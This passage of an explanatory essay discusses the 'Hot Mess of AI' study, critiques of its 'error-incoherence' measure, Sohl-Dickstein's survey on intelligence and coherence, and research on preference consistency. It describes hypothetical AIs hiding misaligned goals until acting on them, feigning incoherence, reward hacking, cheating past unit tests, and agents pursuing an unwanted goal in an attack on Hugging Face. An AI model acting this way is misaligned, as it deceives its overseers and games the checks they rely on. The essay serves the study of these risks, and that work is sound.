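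Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but the bias fell much faster. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. If this were true of AI in general, it would be good news for alignment, because a system would have the right goal before it became very good at pursuing goals.

RobertM objected that the small networks were biased because they lacked the ability to stay on the correct path and got stuck, not because they had a different goal. David Johnston, who partly defended the study in the discussion, thought the result was still evidence that models learn the right target first, though he was unsure how strong that evidence was.

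The training data limits what the experiment can show about this. Every example came from a program heading for the correct point, so there were never two goals that fitted the data equally well. In CoinRun there were, and the agent learned the wrong behaviour while keeping its skills. An experiment closer to CoinRun would train the networks on paths that lead to two different targets at once, then separate the targets.

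### A small error that is mostly variance

RobertM objected mainly to the word "incoherence". In ordinary English it suggests a system too muddled to achieve much, but the study used it for a ratio that doesn't depend on the size of the error. Here are two invented systems, with the error that would remain after averaging ten independent attempts.

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence | Total error after averaging |
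|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.091 |
| System B | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.00019 |

System B is far more "incoherent" than system A, but its total error is a hundred times smaller, and it almost always does nearly what its target requires. RobertM used a similar example to ask why a high incoherence score should reassure anyone that a model won't pursue goals that conflict with people's interests. A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent.

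The researchers separated the share of variance from the amount of error to find out what the remaining failures look like, however rare they become. A member of the team also argued that system B is in a much better position because, when it does go wrong, its attempts will not all push in the same direction and so are less likely to add up to a sustained effort.

The last column of the table supports this to some extent. Averaging removes most of system B's error and hardly any of system A's. The researchers confirmed the effect with o4-mini, whose variance fell roughly in proportion to the number of answers they averaged, while its bias stayed the same. But averaging works for answers and not for most actions, because a single attempt can do damage that the other attempts don't undo, such as deleting a database.

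The two sides also disagreed about deception. RobertM said the study practically assumed away AIs that hide their goals. The team member replied that such an AI would consistently pursue an unwanted outcome, which would show up as bias. But the bias would show up only once the AI acted on its goal. Until then, it would answer benchmark questions as well as it could, and its few errors might look random. The study could detect a hidden goal only if its tests included a situation where the model chose to pursue it.

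Another reader pointed out that varied behaviour can be a sign of skill. A good rock-paper-scissors player chooses at random, because an opponent could exploit any pattern. This player would look very incoherent if measured against a fixed target move.

### What the researchers conceded

One of the researchers soon replied to RobertM that the team agreed with some of the criticism. The team had caused confusion by using "coherence" for something more specific, which this researcher would rather call "cross-sample error-consistency". The study had not measured how few errors a model makes, or whether its errors within a single attempt are consistent with each other. The researcher also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

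The team then revised both the paper and the blog post about it. They now mostly use the term "error-incoherence". In the original post they had called the results "evidence" about future failures, and in the new one they call them "a piece of evidence". A heading that had read "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" now refers only to errors. Hägele and colleagues also added a paragraph on the limits of their method. They describe the relationship between error-incoherence and intelligence as "inconsistent", and the conference version of *The Hot Mess of AI* calls the effect of model size "task and experiment dependent".

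The revision kept the paper's main conclusion, a prediction that AIs will sometimes cause industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. Johnston suggested a more modest summary, that the study gives only very slight support to the idea that far more advanced systems will fail through confusion more often than through scheming. He reasoned that a system with excellent skills and a wrong goal should fail consistently, because it can identify the best way to achieve that goal. Inconsistent failures are therefore slight evidence against the idea that skills carry over to new situations better than goals do. His view seems about right for the models in the study, though after a year of progress they are a less useful guide to the most capable models.

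### The essay behind the study

The idea of a hot mess comes from Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023). Sohl-Dickstein, who later co-wrote the study, noticed that humans are the smartest creatures on the planet but constantly sabotage themselves and change their minds. He suggested that greater intelligence generally makes an agent's behaviour less coherent.

He tested this with a survey of people he knew, nearly all of them researchers in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them made a list of 60 entities, made up of animals, plants, famous people, organizations and AI models. Five people ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence, and this held for living things, organizations and AI models.

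Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and listed several of its weaknesses. The group was small, and its members disagreed widely about coherence. They may also have judged clever creatures to be incoherent because they didn't understand what the creatures were doing. A crow, for example, may seem less purposeful than a sea anemone only because it does many more things that puzzle us.

Lauro Langosco, who worked on the CoinRun experiments, raised a more basic objection, which *Notes on the Hot Mess Theory of AI Misalignment* (2023) quotes with approval. He thought the important question was how much influence a system has on its surroundings. Humans may be a hot mess, but they build roads and helicopters, which would never appear by accident. A system that is good enough at achieving outcomes is dangerous even if it is incoherent. The notes add the example of the US Congress, which ranked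 among the least coherent organizations in the survey. If Congress could achieve almost anything it wanted, it would still gather power and resources effectively.

Sohl-Dickstein had partly anticipated this. He suggested that an agent's effective capability is roughly its raw capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with a raw capability of 10 that applies 90 percent of it coherently has an effective capability of 9, while one with a raw capability of 100 that applies only half has 50. The second agent is less coherent but more than five times as effective, so a fall in coherence makes an agent safer only if it outweighs the rise in raw capability. Neither the survey nor the later study measured whether it does.

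Another reader of the essay argued that developers select for this product anyway, because an AI that is brilliant but scattered will do badly in training and lose customers to one that finishes its work.

Sohl-Dickstein also thought incoherence had the advantage of being obvious at every stage of development, whereas a coherent AI with a subtly wrong goal might seem cooperative until it turned on people. One objection in the notes is that a very clever system could pretend to be less coherent than it is.

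### Are models becoming more consistent in what they prefer?

Other researchers study coherence by asking models what they prefer. A coherent model that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025 that larger models have more consistent preferences. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) accepts this result and adds that developers increasingly train for coherence directly, for example by teaching models to behave the same way when an irrelevant detail of the prompt changes. It expects multi-agent systems to increase the pressure toward coherence, because agents that work together need to predict one another.

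*Incoherent Values?* (2026) disputes how coherent these preferences are. It gave models series of statements that varied by degree and checked whether their preferences rose steadily from one level to the next. The models were less coherent than the earlier work had suggested, and reasoning mattered more than size. The smallest model scored 58.2 percent with reasoning, while two larger versions without it scored 54.1 and 41.3 percent.

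The two studies measured different things, so this result does not contradict the finding that longer reasoning makes errors less consistent. A model could have a stable order of preferences and still make scattered errors in a long calculation. Neither result shows whether an agent will stick to an unwanted goal over days of work. Many agents did pursue such a goal for days in the attack on Hugging Face, which is hard to reconcile with a general expectation that AI systems become incoherent on long tasks.

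### Why reward hacking matters more

The "Hot Mess" study divides bias into the gap between what a model does on average and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the designers intended. Greater capability should shrink the first gap, along with the variance. It does not affect the second, because a better-trained model only gets closer to the objective it was given. This is the study's most useful conclusion for preventing accidents, and it does not depend on the disputed results about model size.

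Suppose the training objective differs from the intended one by 0.1, and the model has learned the training objective perfectly on average. The squared bias is then 0.01. If the variance is 0.09, the error-incoherence is 0.9, and the model's errors look mostly inconsistent. If further training reduces the variance to 0.0001, the error-incoherence falls to about 0.01. The total error is smaller, but nearly all of it now comes from consistent pursuit of the wrong objective.

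For this reason, Hägele and colleagues think researchers should worry relatively more about reward hacking and badly chosen training goals, and less about a perfect optimizer with a goal that nobody trained it to pursue. They believe their tasks had no serious flaw of this kind, so their measurements don't show how large the second gap is in practice.

Measuring it would require a target independent of the reward, and open-ended work often doesn't have one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* notes that researchers still have no established way to determine an agent's goal. Even the SWE-Bench experiment used unit tests as its target, so a model that cheated its way past them every time would have had no measured error.
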